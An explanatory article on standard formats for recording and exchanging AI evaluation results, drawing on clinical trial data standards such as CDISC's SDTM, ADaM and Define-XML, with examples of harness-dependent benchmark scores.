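# Standard formats for exchanging and submitting AI evaluation results and metadata

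## What an evaluation record is and why its format matters

An AI evaluation is a test, run under a stated procedure, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A run produces scores, transcripts of the system's inputs and outputs, and some description of the tester's setup. An evaluation record is the file or database entry that describes one such run. Laboratories, testing tools and public leaderboards each keep records in their own format. Anyone comparing results from two of these sources has to translate between formats first, and often finds that a detail the comparison depends on is missing. A standard format would remove the need for translation and make missing details visible. Clinical research faced a similar problem earlier, and some of the vocabulary for describing it comes from that field's main standards body, the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC).

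### One model, two scores

The usual example is LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It has published scores of both 63.7 percent and 48.8 percent on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The model and the questions were the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that feeds test items to a model, collects its outputs and scores them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a shared file format for results.

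The detective work is in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by the company that ran the leaderboard in question. Users had noticed that LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that built MMLU, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, which the leaderboard relied on. Four of the eight models came out like this, in percent:

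| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 65B on EleutherAI's harness, but on the Berkeley code and HELM it scores more than six points below LLaMA 65B and also trails LLaMA 30B. No fixed correction would reconcile the scores, because LLaMA 65B scores about 15 points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on the other two, while GPT-NeoX 20B, a weak model that otherwise scores near the 25 percent expected from guessing, scores at least seven points higher.

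Even this well-known case is reported inconsistently. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), gives the score as 63.4, and Hugging Face credits the 63.7 to the Berkeley code in its text but to HELM in its table. A few tenths of a point don't affect the argument, but the inconsistencies show how easily a score is separated from its provenance, meaning who produced it, from what source, and how they are related to the model's developer.

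The models in the table are old, but the problem persists. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, more than two dozen harnesses exist, and scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

### From one question to a score

One MMLU question helps show how a 15-point difference can arise. It asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, A, is that the crisis damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism.

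Each harness first puts the question into a slightly different prompt. Berkeley's code opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy. HELM keeps that line and adds "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness drops the opening line, keeps "Question:", and adds "Choices:" before the answers. All three put five solved examples before the question, because a model does better when it has seen the expected form of answer. Using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or computing budget to improve a model's performance in this way is called elicitation.

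A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and writes text by picking tokens one after another. A harness can therefore read the model's output either as probabilities or as written text.

The largest differences between the three programs lie in the grader, which is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a rule in the code; in other evaluations it may be a separate program, a person or another model. Berkeley's rule looks at the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest. If the model's likeliest next word was really "Zygote" (Hugging Face's example), it still gets the point so long as A outranks B, C and D. HELM has the model write its answer and checks for the letter, so "Zygote" earns nothing. EleutherAI's harness, in the version of January 2023, compared whole answers, letter and text together. For an answer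 made of tokens t₁ to tₙ it computed

log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ),

where each probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. An option allowed the harness to divide the sum by n, so that an answer's length would not tip the balance. The answer with the highest total won. Under this rule a model can favour the letter A and still lose the point, because the wording of some other answer is a likelier string of English.

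Each item is graded 1 or 0, and the aggregate result is the percentage of items graded 1 over the whole test, such as 63.7 or 48.8. The instance-level data are the prompt, output and score for each item. Evaluators usually publish only the aggregate, and nobody can tell from 48.8 alone which rule produced it.

Metadata describe how a result came about and what it means. For a LLaMA 65B result, they would include the harness and its version, the prompt template, the number of solved examples in the prompt and the grading rule. A schema is a formal list of such fields that gives their types and states which ones are required. Because the list is formal, a program can validate a file by checking it against the schema. Today, two evaluators who used different grading rules both write "MMLU". A controlled vocabulary, which is a maintained list of permitted terms, would make them name those rules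 differently.

Agents use tools and work through many steps. They run inside a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The choice of scaffold also affects scores. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected from CocoaBench, an agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 percent in each of two scaffolds and 36.6 percent in a third. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, inflates scores. It can leave no trace in the run, so every field in a record can be accurate even when the score is inflated.

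### Acquiring, exchanging, submitting and archiving

Clinical research divides the work of a data standard into four tasks: acquisition, exchange, submission and archive. The list comes from CDISC's description of what it has built. Cohen Veterans Bioscience's *Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC)* reproduces that description under the heading "Mission", but the mission itself is stated in the next sentence, which concerns platform-independent standards that let information systems work together and lists no tasks. CDISC quotes only that sentence as its mission in an overview of its SHARE project.

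The four words were nonetheless a stock phrase in the organisation. Kush and Siegmann, in *Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium*, use them to describe the purpose of CDISC's standards (Kush wrote for CDISC itself), and CDISC members interviewed by Applied Clinical Trials explained acquisition as collection and submission as reporting. The division is still useful, although by its *2019 Annual Report* CDISC had replaced the list in its statement of what it does with language about clarity and impact.

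Acquisition means capturing the data while the test runs. It comes first because much of what evaluators don't save then cannot be recovered. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of the results in their database do not identify the service through which the model ran. Many of those results come from academic papers, and some evaluators may well have known the service but not reported it, but readers cannot tell when this happened.

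Researchers who compare models or study the tests depend on shared evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues report that without a common format, a large analysis can take weeks of data wrangling before any research starts, and may be impossible without rerunning the tests.

Sending results to a regulator is called submission, and the regulator sets the terms. It has to check what it receives, which is often against the sender's interests. According to a Duke University discussion guide (2020), CDISC's standards let the US Food and Drug Administration spend less effort on loosely structured data and, if the sponsor implements them properly, trace a submitted figure to its source data. For LLaMA 65B, the equivalent would be tracing the score of 48.8 back to the probabilities the harness compared on the foreign-policy question.

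Archiving evaluation records helps auditors who check results years later, but the LLaMA case shows that problems can arise within months. Soon after the discrepancy came to light, volunteers around EleutherAI rewrote the harness's MMLU code so that its scores would match Berkeley's. "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" therefore refers to different procedures before and after the change. An auditor who knew only the harness's name would rerun the test, presumably get a score near 63, and suspect whoever had reported 48.8. Hugging Face avoided this problem by publishing the identifiers of the exact code versions it had used.

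### Data format, reporting checklist, method standard

People who call for "standards" in AI evaluation can mean any of three things. A data format, such as Every Eval Ever, specifies which fields a results file has and what may go in them. A reporting checklist, such as STREAM, which covers safety evaluations, lists the information a document must include, and ordinary prose can satisfy it. A method standard specifies how the evaluator must run the test.

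Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) illustrates what a method standard for MMLU might contain. The Stanford group gave every model the same five examples per subject and had each model write out the letter of its answer. It published all the raw prompts and predictions, and compared its scores with the ones developers had claimed. Although the protocol was designed to be uniform, Anthropic's Claude needed different prompts from the other models.

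The LLaMA discrepancy has produced two remedies. EleutherAI's volunteers changed the evaluation procedure, and Hugging Face began rerunning its whole leaderboard on the new code. Batzner and colleagues would instead change the record format, so that both scores stay in the database as valid records, each naming its harness, and the user decides whether to compare them.

Standardizing the test method makes scores comparable, but people must first agree on the right method, and Hugging Face could not name one. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters helps weak models, perhaps too much, by ruling out every other reply, and closed commercial models do not always expose those probabilities. A record format can be adopted without that agreement, but its files will then contain scores that are not comparable, and readers will have to check the harness field to notice.

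A correctly formatted record can also describe a faulty test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, converted both Stanford's published records and their own reruns into the Every Eval Ever format, and compared the two item by item. On a reasoning benchmark called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, the published outputs of one model, Pythia, were empty, and HELM had scored them zero. In the rerun, Pythia wrote answers and scored low but above zero. The published zeros resulted from a fault in the software that served the model and did not measure its reasoning. The published record is still a valid file, because an empty string counts as text and the score field holds a number. It could also meet a reporting checklist, provided the report named the model, the benchmark and the settings.

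A stricter validator could, and probably should, flag empty outputs, but it would catch only the faults someone had thought to check for. Conversion can also introduce faults. When a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score for an item, the Every Eval Ever converter writes 0.0 and marks the answer as wrong, so a missing score looks the same as a wrong answer.

Method standards are the hardest of the three to establish. *Role of Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, called the lack of consensus technical standards for AI evaluations a barrier to assurance. It also cautioned that some standards specify how to measure a risk without setting a limit on it, and that complying with such a standard does not show that the risk is acceptably managed.

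### How the need came to be recognised

Machine learning researchers developed ways to document datasets and models before they turned to evaluation results. Datasheets for Datasets proposed that dataset makers describe their datasets, and in 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe models and their intended uses. Both are closer to reporting checklists than to data formats, since they consist of questions that people answer in prose. Croissant, published in 2024, is a machine-readable metadata format for datasets. Batzner and colleagues count all three as forerunners and argue that evaluation results still had nothing comparable. Several groups had suggested what evaluators should report, but none of the suggestions covered the low-level details of a run that are needed to compare results.

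IBM Research dates the search for a common format to the Evaluating Evaluations workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, where the organisers borrowed Croissant's open, iterative way of designing a standard. By 2025 the EvalEval coalition had a project to develop one. *A Standardized Format for AI Evaluation Data*, by Batzner, Choshen and Majumdar, set out a plan to capture "the complete evaluation lifecycle", from prompts, datasets and settings to outputs, metrics and metadata. Laboratories were repeating expensive evaluations that others had already run, results were hard to reproduce, and analysis across many models was harder still. The plan also included a shared repository and connections to existing evaluation harnesses, so that evaluators would not have to fill in the format by hand. It listed the research uses of storage, retrieval, sharing and comparison, but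 not submission to a regulator.

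## How clinical trial data are standardised from collection to analysis

Clinical researchers wrote their standards for submitting data to regulators, unlike the planners of the AI evaluation format. CDISC developed its guide to tabulating trial data "to support data submitted to a regulatory authority", according to its website, as quoted by Medical Data Models, an online library of trial forms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, requires CDISC formats for most of the trial data in drug applications.

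A trial's data pass through two sets of tables. The first contains the measurements as the clinic took them, and the second contains the numbers that the statisticians analyse. CDISC has a standard for each set, a third for the form that the clinic fills in, and a fourth for a machine-readable description of the tables.

In a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug, a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) is 140 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) before the first dose and 128 mmHg at week eight. The company reports a change of −12 mmHg.

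### From the form to the first table

Clinic staff first enter a participant's data on a case report form, usually on a screen now. CDASH (Clinical Data Acquisition Standards Harmonization) is CDISC's standard for the questions on these forms and the names of the answers. On a vital-signs form in Medical Data Models, the systolic blood pressure field takes a whole number in mmHg. Its CDASH name is BP.SYSBP.VSORRES, and a note assigns its contents to two columns of the table used at the next stage, VSORRES for the value and VSORRESU for the unit. Another field records where on the body staff took the reading, with LEFT ARM as the example. Staff enter only the number, such as 128, because the form's design already fixes the unit and the destination columns.

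The next table follows SDTM, which CDISC first published as the *Study Data Tabulation Model* (2004). SDTM sorts a trial's data into domains, one for each kind of observation: VS for vital signs, AE for adverse events, LB for laboratory results and so on. Every measurement in VS gets its own row, so a reading of 128 over 82 takes up two. For the patient's systolic pressure, the main columns would look like this:

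| Column | Meaning | Before treatment | Week eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| USUBJID | Subject | 015 | 015 |
| VSSEQ | Row number for this subject | 4 | 19 |
| VSTESTCD | Test code | SYSBP | SYSBP |
| VSORRES | Result as collected | 140 | 128 |
| VSORRESU | Unit as collected | mmHg | mmHg |
| VSSTRESN | Result in the standard unit | 140 | 128 |
| VSSTRESU | Standard unit | mmHg | mmHg |
| VISIT | Visit | BASELINE | WEEK 8 |

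The column names follow a pattern. VSSTRESN, for example, stands for Vital Signs, STandard RESult, Numeric. Here the collected and standard results are identical because the clinic measured in the standard unit. If it had measured in kilopascals, VSORRES would hold 18.7, with kPa beside it, and VSSTRESN would still hold 140. Analysts get every participant's result in the same unit, and anyone who suspects a conversion error can redo the conversion from the original value.

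A vital-signs table from a CDISC pilot project, documented under the name *vs*, also has columns that record how each measurement was taken and whether it was skipped. Blood pressure depends on posture, so VSPOS gives the patient's position. If a nurse takes two readings in week eight, one after the patient has been lying down for five minutes and another after a minute standing, the time-point columns distinguish them. If staff skipped a measurement, its row has NOT DONE in the VSSTAT column and no result.

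### The second table

Statisticians calculate the −12, which is not in the SDTM table, in a separate table that follows ADaM, the Analysis Data Model. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Analysis Data Model (ADaM)* gives traceability as ADaM's fundamental principle, meaning that every analysis variable should be traceable to SDTM and from there to the form.

ADaM has three standard structures. One is for facts about each participant, such as age and treatment group. The other two are the Basic Data Structure, which suits measurements, and the Occurrence Data Structure, which suits events. The analysis usually dictates the choice. As Gonzalez (2025), in *Which ADaM Data Structure Is Most Appropriate?*, explains, statisticians can analyse change from baseline only in the Basic Data Structure and count adverse events only in the occurrence structure. The patient's blood pressure therefore goes into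 the former:

| USUBJID | PARAMCD | AVISIT | AVAL | BASE | CHG | VSSEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 015 | SYSBP | Baseline | 140 | 140 | | 4 |
| 015 | SYSBP | Week 8 | 128 | 140 | −12 | 19 |

PARAMCD identifies what the row measures, AVAL is the value for analysis, BASE is the baseline and CHG is the change:

CHG = AVAL − BASE = 128 − 140 = −12.

Somebody had to decide that 140 was the baseline. Suppose the patient had also had a reading of 144 at a screening visit a week earlier. Statisticians who use the last reading before treatment get a baseline of 140 and a change of −12. If they average the two readings, the baseline is 142 and the change is −14. ADaM allows both definitions. According to *A Guide to the ADaM Basic Data Structure for Dataset Designers* (2014), analysts can add derived rows to apply an alternative definition of baseline, summarise several rows or fill in missing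 data.

Filled-in values probably deserve the closest look. If the patient misses the week-eight visit, the statisticians might carry forward a week-four reading of 131. The ADaM table then has a week-eight row with the value 131 and LOCF (last observation carried forward) in the DTYPE column. The SDTM table has no week-eight result for this patient, so a reviewer who compares the two can see that the 131 came from a rule rather than a week-eight measurement.

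### Tracing the −12 back to the form

Suppose an FDA reviewer doubts the −12. She needs to know how each column was produced, which CDISC's Define-XML format records. A Define-XML file lists every variable in the tables with its label, type, permitted terms and origin and, for calculated variables, the method.

She starts at the week-eight row of the analysis table. The Define-XML entry for CHG lists its origin as derived and its method as AVAL minus BASE, so she has two numbers to check. The entry for AVAL points to VSSTRESN in the vital-signs table, where the patient has many rows. She can find the right one because the programmer copied its row number, 19, into the analysis table. Row 19 contains 128 mmHg, along with the date and the patient's position. The result as collected, VSORRES, is also 128, so nobody converted it. The entry for VSORRES lists its origin as collected and gives a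 page number in the annotated case report form, a blank copy of the form with the SDTM names written beside the fields. On that page she finds the box that the nurse filled in. She then traces the BASE value, 140, in the same way, starting from row 4.

*MDR Concepts Home*, a demonstration by the software company Sycamore Informatics, contains links of this kind. In its analysis table, the codes for blood pressure, height and weight have the origin "Predecessor" and a pointer to VSTESTCD. The code for body mass index has the origin "Assigned" because a program calculates the index and adds new rows for it.

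The data can be traced back only as far as the collection form. An inspector at the clinic has to check the form against the patient's chart to see whether the nurse entered what the monitor showed.

In its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), FDA recommends that companies supplement machine-readable descriptions of their data with reviewer's guides, PDF documents that explain anything unusual in the data. The reviewer's guide for analysis data repeats some material from the protocol and the study report so that reviewers have a single place to start. Companies must still submit the Define-XML file.

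Traceability also creates some tedious work. ADaM tables contain columns copied from SDTM, but companies describe the two sets of tables in separate Define-XML files. Someone preparing a submission asked PHUSE, an association of data specialists in the drug industry, whether FDA's rule on column widths applies to each set separately or to both together.

### Controlled terminology and MedDRA

SYSBP is useful as a label only if everyone uses it. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) publishes CDISC's lists of permitted terms. NCI's *Define-XML Terminology* (2020) gives each term a permanent code, a submission value (the exact text to put in the file), synonyms and a definition. Each list is either extensible, meaning that a company may add a term when nothing on the list fits, or closed. One list covers the words for a variable's origin, such as "Predecessor".

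Free text causes little trouble within a single trial, where the staff know what they meant, but it causes problems when someone pools data from several trials. One company writes "SBP" for systolic blood pressure, another writes "Sys BP", and a third writes "BP, seated", which could mean systolic or diastolic pressure. Someone has to work out what each variant means, and the third company's records may not contain enough information to tell.

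Recording the same adverse event under different names can hide a danger. For example, suppose three trials of the same drug each have 1,000 patients, two of whom have heart attacks. Staff record these as "heart attack" in the first trial, "MI" in the second and "myocardial infarct" in the third. A program that counts identical phrases would list three different events with two cases each. A reviewer looking for events with five or more cases would then miss that six of the 3,000 patients had the same event.

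The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) deals with this problem. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. A coder matches the words on the form to one of MedDRA's lowest-level terms, such as "Heart attack". That term belongs to the preferred term "Myocardial infarction", which belongs to increasingly broad groups, up to "Cardiac disorders". Analysts can count at whichever level suits the question. SDTM keeps the original words in one column and the preferred term in another, so a reviewer can check the coder's judgement.

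Each MedDRA term has a numeric code, so reports in different languages can be counted together. The dictionary is available in 27 languages, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a news item on ICH's meeting of November 2025. Coding still requires judgement, and two coders can read "chest discomfort after climbing stairs" differently. The terms also change with new releases, so anyone pooling old trials may first have to recode them to a single version.

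The opposite mistake is to give different things the same name. Psoriasis trials often use a severity score called PASI, which has several versions. The FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (2026) lists four (Feldman, Berth-Jones, EMA and Fredriksson), and the agency tested a separate proposed data structure for each. If the data were labelled only "PASI", analysts wouldn't know which version was used. People comparing language models have the same problem with scores labelled only "MMLU".

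### The file formats

Companies send FDA their tables as SAS version 5 transport files, usually called XPT. SAS is a company that makes statistical software, but the format is open and other vendors' programs can read and write it. XPT is by far the oldest part of the system. FDA has required it since 1999, and it builds on a format from 1989, according to a column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026).

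The format has restrictions that reflect its age. Under the conformance guide, variable names can have at most eight characters, which is why SDTM has columns with names like VSSTRESN, and labels can have at most 40. Both must use plain ASCII, the basic English character set. FDA permits a wider set for the data themselves but advises against it, because software may display the characters wrongly or cut values short. Labels must not contain an unbalanced apostrophe, such as the one in FDA's example, "Parkinson's". Companies must also split any table larger than 5 gigabytes and send both the pieces and the whole table.

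XPT also wastes space because every value in a text column takes up the column's full width, however short the value is. If the longest patient identifier has 18 characters and the column allows 200, each row contains at least 182 characters of padding, or 182 megabytes over a million rows. FDA therefore asks companies to trim each column to the length of its longest value. Companies cannot save the space through compression, because FDA does not accept compressed XPT files.

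CDISC has a different format for moving data between the systems that collect them. The Operational Data Model (ODM) uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. An ODM file follows the structure of a trial. The study contains subjects, each subject has visits, each visit has forms, and each form has items, one of which holds the 128. The file can also record changes. If the nurse first typed 182 and then corrected it, the file can contain both numbers, along with who made the correction and when, while the SDTM row has only 128. Define-XML is an extension of ODM.

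Dataset-JSON, the candidate to replace XPT, is CDISC's way of putting a table into JSON, a text format that many web services use to exchange data. According to FDA's notice *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards* (2025), the agency compared JSON, XML and a newer version of XPT in 2022 and found JSON the best. The notice also reports that a pilot with CDISC and PHUSE, which ran from September 2023 to April 2024, found that Dataset-JSON could work as a transport format. CDISC released an improved version 1.1 in December 2024, according to Cytel's *Dataset-JSON and CORE*. In April 2025, FDA asked the public whether it should accept the new format.

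Marc Ellison, who works for the software company Instem, read all 40 responses to the FDA about Dataset-JSON and counted 35 in favour of the format (*I read all the FDA feedback on Dataset-JSON*). Duke-Margolis (2025), a health-policy institute, pointed out that a Dataset-JSON file can link to its Define-XML description, but an XPT file cannot.

FDA then ran a further test of Dataset-JSON to check whether the files would arrive and whether the data would remain intact after conversion to JSON and back. Industry volunteers supplied data from five clinical and three nonclinical studies, each in three versions: the original XPT files, the same data converted to JSON, and the JSON converted back to XPT. FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026) concluded that Dataset-JSON "does not demonstrate superiority over existing processes" and that adopting it too early could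 make reviewers less productive.

That conclusion is hard to judge because the assessment includes no figures from the test, and the test was a poor way to look for superiority. The volunteers made every JSON file from an XPT file, so the data could not include the longer names or other features that XPT rules out. The earlier pilot had a similar limitation. According to Clinical Leader (2023), it focused mainly on fitting Dataset-JSON into existing processes, with tools to convert the files into the formats that analysts already used. Using a new format this way adds a conversion step and reveals little about its advantages. Still, FDA's worry about productivity is reasonable, because its reviewers have built their tools around the old files.

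As of June 2026, XPT was still the format for submissions. FDA listed the development and testing of Dataset-JSON as in progress and its adoption as pending, and had set no dates for the next tests. The agency's website could easily give a different impression, because in May 2026 its *Study Data Standards Resources* page still described the initial results as indicating "potential use as a replacement for XPT v5".

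### Turning the protocol into data

The tables depend on the protocol, the document in which the trial's designers set out, before any patient arrives, how researchers will run the trial. It specifies the visit at week eight, the seated position and change from baseline as the outcome. Protocols have traditionally been prose, so one person retypes the schedule of visits into the software that produces the forms, and another retypes it for the statisticians. Both have to do it again when the protocol is amended.

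ICH adopted a common structure for trial protocols, *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025), on 19 November 2025, three years after releasing a draft for consultation. Usually called M11, after its number in ICH's series, it consists of a template, a technical specification and a guideline that explains the approach. According to PHUSE's summary, the template sets the headings, standard wording, data fields and terms. The specification adds the details software needs to process each field, including whether it is mandatory and how many times it may occur (its cardinality), as GMP Compliance's *Update on the ICH M11 CeSHArP Technical Specification* explains. For example, a trial might have exactly one full title but any number of secondary objectives. FDA announced its own edition, *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), in May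 2026 and labels it nonbinding guidance.

M11 describes a document, whereas CDISC's Unified Study Definitions Model (USDM) describes the trial's design as a set of linked objects: objectives, outcomes, treatment groups, visits and the activities at each visit. In the blood-pressure trial, "week eight" would be one object and "measure vital signs" another, with a link between them. If the designers moved the visit to week ten, they would change one object, and software could then update the protocol's schedule and the form setup. It is unclear how much retyping this will save, since M11 entered its implementation phase only at the end of 2025.

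### FHIR and OMOP

Hospital software, which doesn't use SDTM, increasingly exchanges data such as blood pressure readings through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). FHIR defines the format of messages between care systems, such as a hospital's reply when a family doctor's software requests a patient's latest reading.

FHIR's layout is different because a doctor wants both figures of a blood pressure reading together. It typically has one "Observation" with two components, systolic and diastolic. HL7 warns in its guide to converting between FHIR and CDISC formats that some systems send two separate records instead, so a converter has to handle both. A bigger difference is that a reading from ordinary care doesn't belong to a planned trial visit. If the patient saw a doctor in weeks seven and ten, somebody has to decide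 which reading, if either, counts as week eight.

OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, is a standard for research on records that already exist. It is a common data model, a fixed set of tables into which each hospital or insurer converts its own database. Researchers can then write one query, for example on how often patients who start a certain blood-pressure drug have a stroke within a year, and send it to twenty institutions. Each institution runs the query locally and returns only the totals, so it doesn't have to share any patient's record. The 128 would be one row among millions, with numeric codes for the test and the unit.

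| Standard | Main use | How it treats the 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SDTM and ADaM | Submitting a planned trial for review | A result at a planned visit, traceable to a form |
| FHIR | Passing patient data between care systems | One part of a blood-pressure observation |
| OMOP | Running the same query on many health databases | A coded row in a table of measurements |

Anyone who wants to use data for a different purpose has to translate it into another format, which is slow. Since 2017, FDA and other US agencies have been mapping OMOP and several rival data models to one another, and to FHIR and SDTM. FDA reported that by June 2026 experts had validated the FHIR-to-SDTM mappings and the project's final report was under review.

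Much of the patient data a trial needs is already in the hospital's record, but the hospital and trial systems don't connect, so trial staff currently copy it by hand from one to the other. FDA writes in its annual assessment that this significantly slows the work and raises the risk of errors. The agency is working with the University of California San Francisco to take data directly from hospital records in I-SPY 2.2, a breast cancer trial.

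### Costs, benefits and complaints

There is little good evidence on how much time or money the standards save, even though many companies have to use them. The "Impact of Requiring Standards" section of FDA's annual assessment measures neither. Figures elsewhere in the assessment cover uptake, which is not evidence that the standards help, because their use is compulsory. In the year to September 2025, 99.5 percent of submissions to FDA's drug centre were electronic, and 96 percent of all submissions followed either the standard folder structure for applications or the standard format for safety reports.

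Practitioners do believe that it matters. One who has worked on cancer trials for more than eight years writes in the 2026 Clinical Leader column that unclear data can delay an application by months compared with data that reviewers can navigate at once. That may well be right, but it is one person's judgement, and it is about clear data, not standardised data. A company can follow the standard and still submit something confusing. A proper test would compare the review times of similar applications with and without standardised data. But FDA requires such data, so hardly any recent applications lack it, and comparisons with older ones would mix the effect of the standards with that of every other change in how FDA works.

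The costs of standardisation are easier to identify than to total. IntuitionLabs' *CDISC Standards* (2025), a vendor's guide, lists training, governance and technical infrastructure as investments a company must make before it benefits. Staff also have to write Define-XML entries and reviewer's guides for every study.

A common complaint is that companies collect data in their own format and convert it to SDTM only when the application is nearly due. By then some gaps can't be filled. If the form had no field for whether the patient was sitting or standing, for example, a programmer can't fill in VSPOS. Companies can avoid this by designing the form with CDASH, so that each answer corresponds to an SDTM variable. FDA recommends that companies plan how to standardise their data early in a drug's development, and suggests discussing the plan even before they apply for permission to test the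 drug in people. Its centre for biological products wants a list of the proposed SDTM domains and variables by the end of the second of the usual three trial phases.

Companies also implement the same standard differently. Gonzalez's paper is about analyses for which two experienced programmers could reasonably choose different ADaM structures. Some programmers simply rename SDTM columns with ADaM names, so the table looks like an analysis dataset but contains no analysis. FDA and CDISC don't entirely agree either. CDISC's guide classes variables as required, expected or permissible, but FDA cautions that it doesn't necessarily require the variables CDISC calls "required". FDA's conformance guide has an appendix on which parts of CDISC's standards do and don't fit the agency's needs. A file can therefore meet CDISC's standards and still lack something that a reviewer wants.

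FDA also revises its requirements slowly. It picked JSON as the best successor to XPT in 2022 but had not adopted it four years later. In May 2026, its current published business rules for study data, which companies check their files against, still dated from May 2019. Some of this caution is justified. In its 2025 notice, FDA acknowledged that changing the submission format could have a significant impact on industry, and a trial can run for years, so a company may have designed its forms long before a new version comes out. FDA therefore ties the required version to the study's start date. Companies don't have to rebuild old studies, but reviewers have to work with several versions of the standard at once, and anyone pooling those studies has to reconcile the versions first.

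## What has to be recorded when an evaluation is run

Evaluators need to record the details of a test when they run it, because running it again later may not test the same thing. Companies that serve models sometimes change the configuration, and a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Both problems come up in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators that a group of government AI institutes completed in July 2026.

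### The model and its settings

Evaluators have to record exactly which version of a model they tested, because one product name can cover several versions. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably had its safeguards removed. A model with safeguards may refuse a question about computer viruses, and many graders would mark the refusal as wrong, so a reader who knows only the product name could mistake refusals for ignorance. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them.

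The access route matters because the same model can perform differently depending on which company serves it. One provider may limit how much text the model can take in, and another may store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). If a model scores five points below its developer's claim and the record doesn't name the provider, readers can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the provider served a weaker version.

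The record should also include the system prompt and the sampling settings. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precedes the user's messages. Sampling settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If either is missing, a second evaluator has to guess it and can't tell whether a different score comes from the guess. Recording both doesn't guarantee identical outputs, since answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because the provider processes requests in batches.

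Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which determines how much they work through a problem before answering. Changing it moved one model's score on a set of puzzle games by tens of percentage points.

### The scaffold: two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two headline scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores came from two harnesses, which differ in what the model can retain. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations (compaction).

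ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at every level of reasoning effort, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. If only the harness were recorded, a reader could tell the scores apart but would attribute the whole 37-point gap to the harness. If reasoning effort is recorded too, the reader can compare scores at the same effort and find a gap of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort hardly affects the score in the Provider Adapter harness but affects it a great deal in the Standard harness, though more effort doesn't always help there, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

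Journalists soon made misleading comparisons between scores reported without their harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The comparison made the whole gain look like the result of one model generation, when part of it came from the change of harness.

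OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a player who forgets every plan after each move will struggle to learn a game.

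ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable across companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It now publishes scores from both harnesses, with labels. That seems right, since one harness shows how models compare under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. To support either use, a record has to include the scaffold's version, its tools and how it handles a long history, as well as its name.

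### Test items, limits and attempts

The same OpenAI post also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 13.3 percent on the benchmark's public games, both with the official harness. The lower score is presumably from the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its headline results. If a record named only the benchmark, the two scores would seem to contradict each other, so it also needs a field for the set of items.

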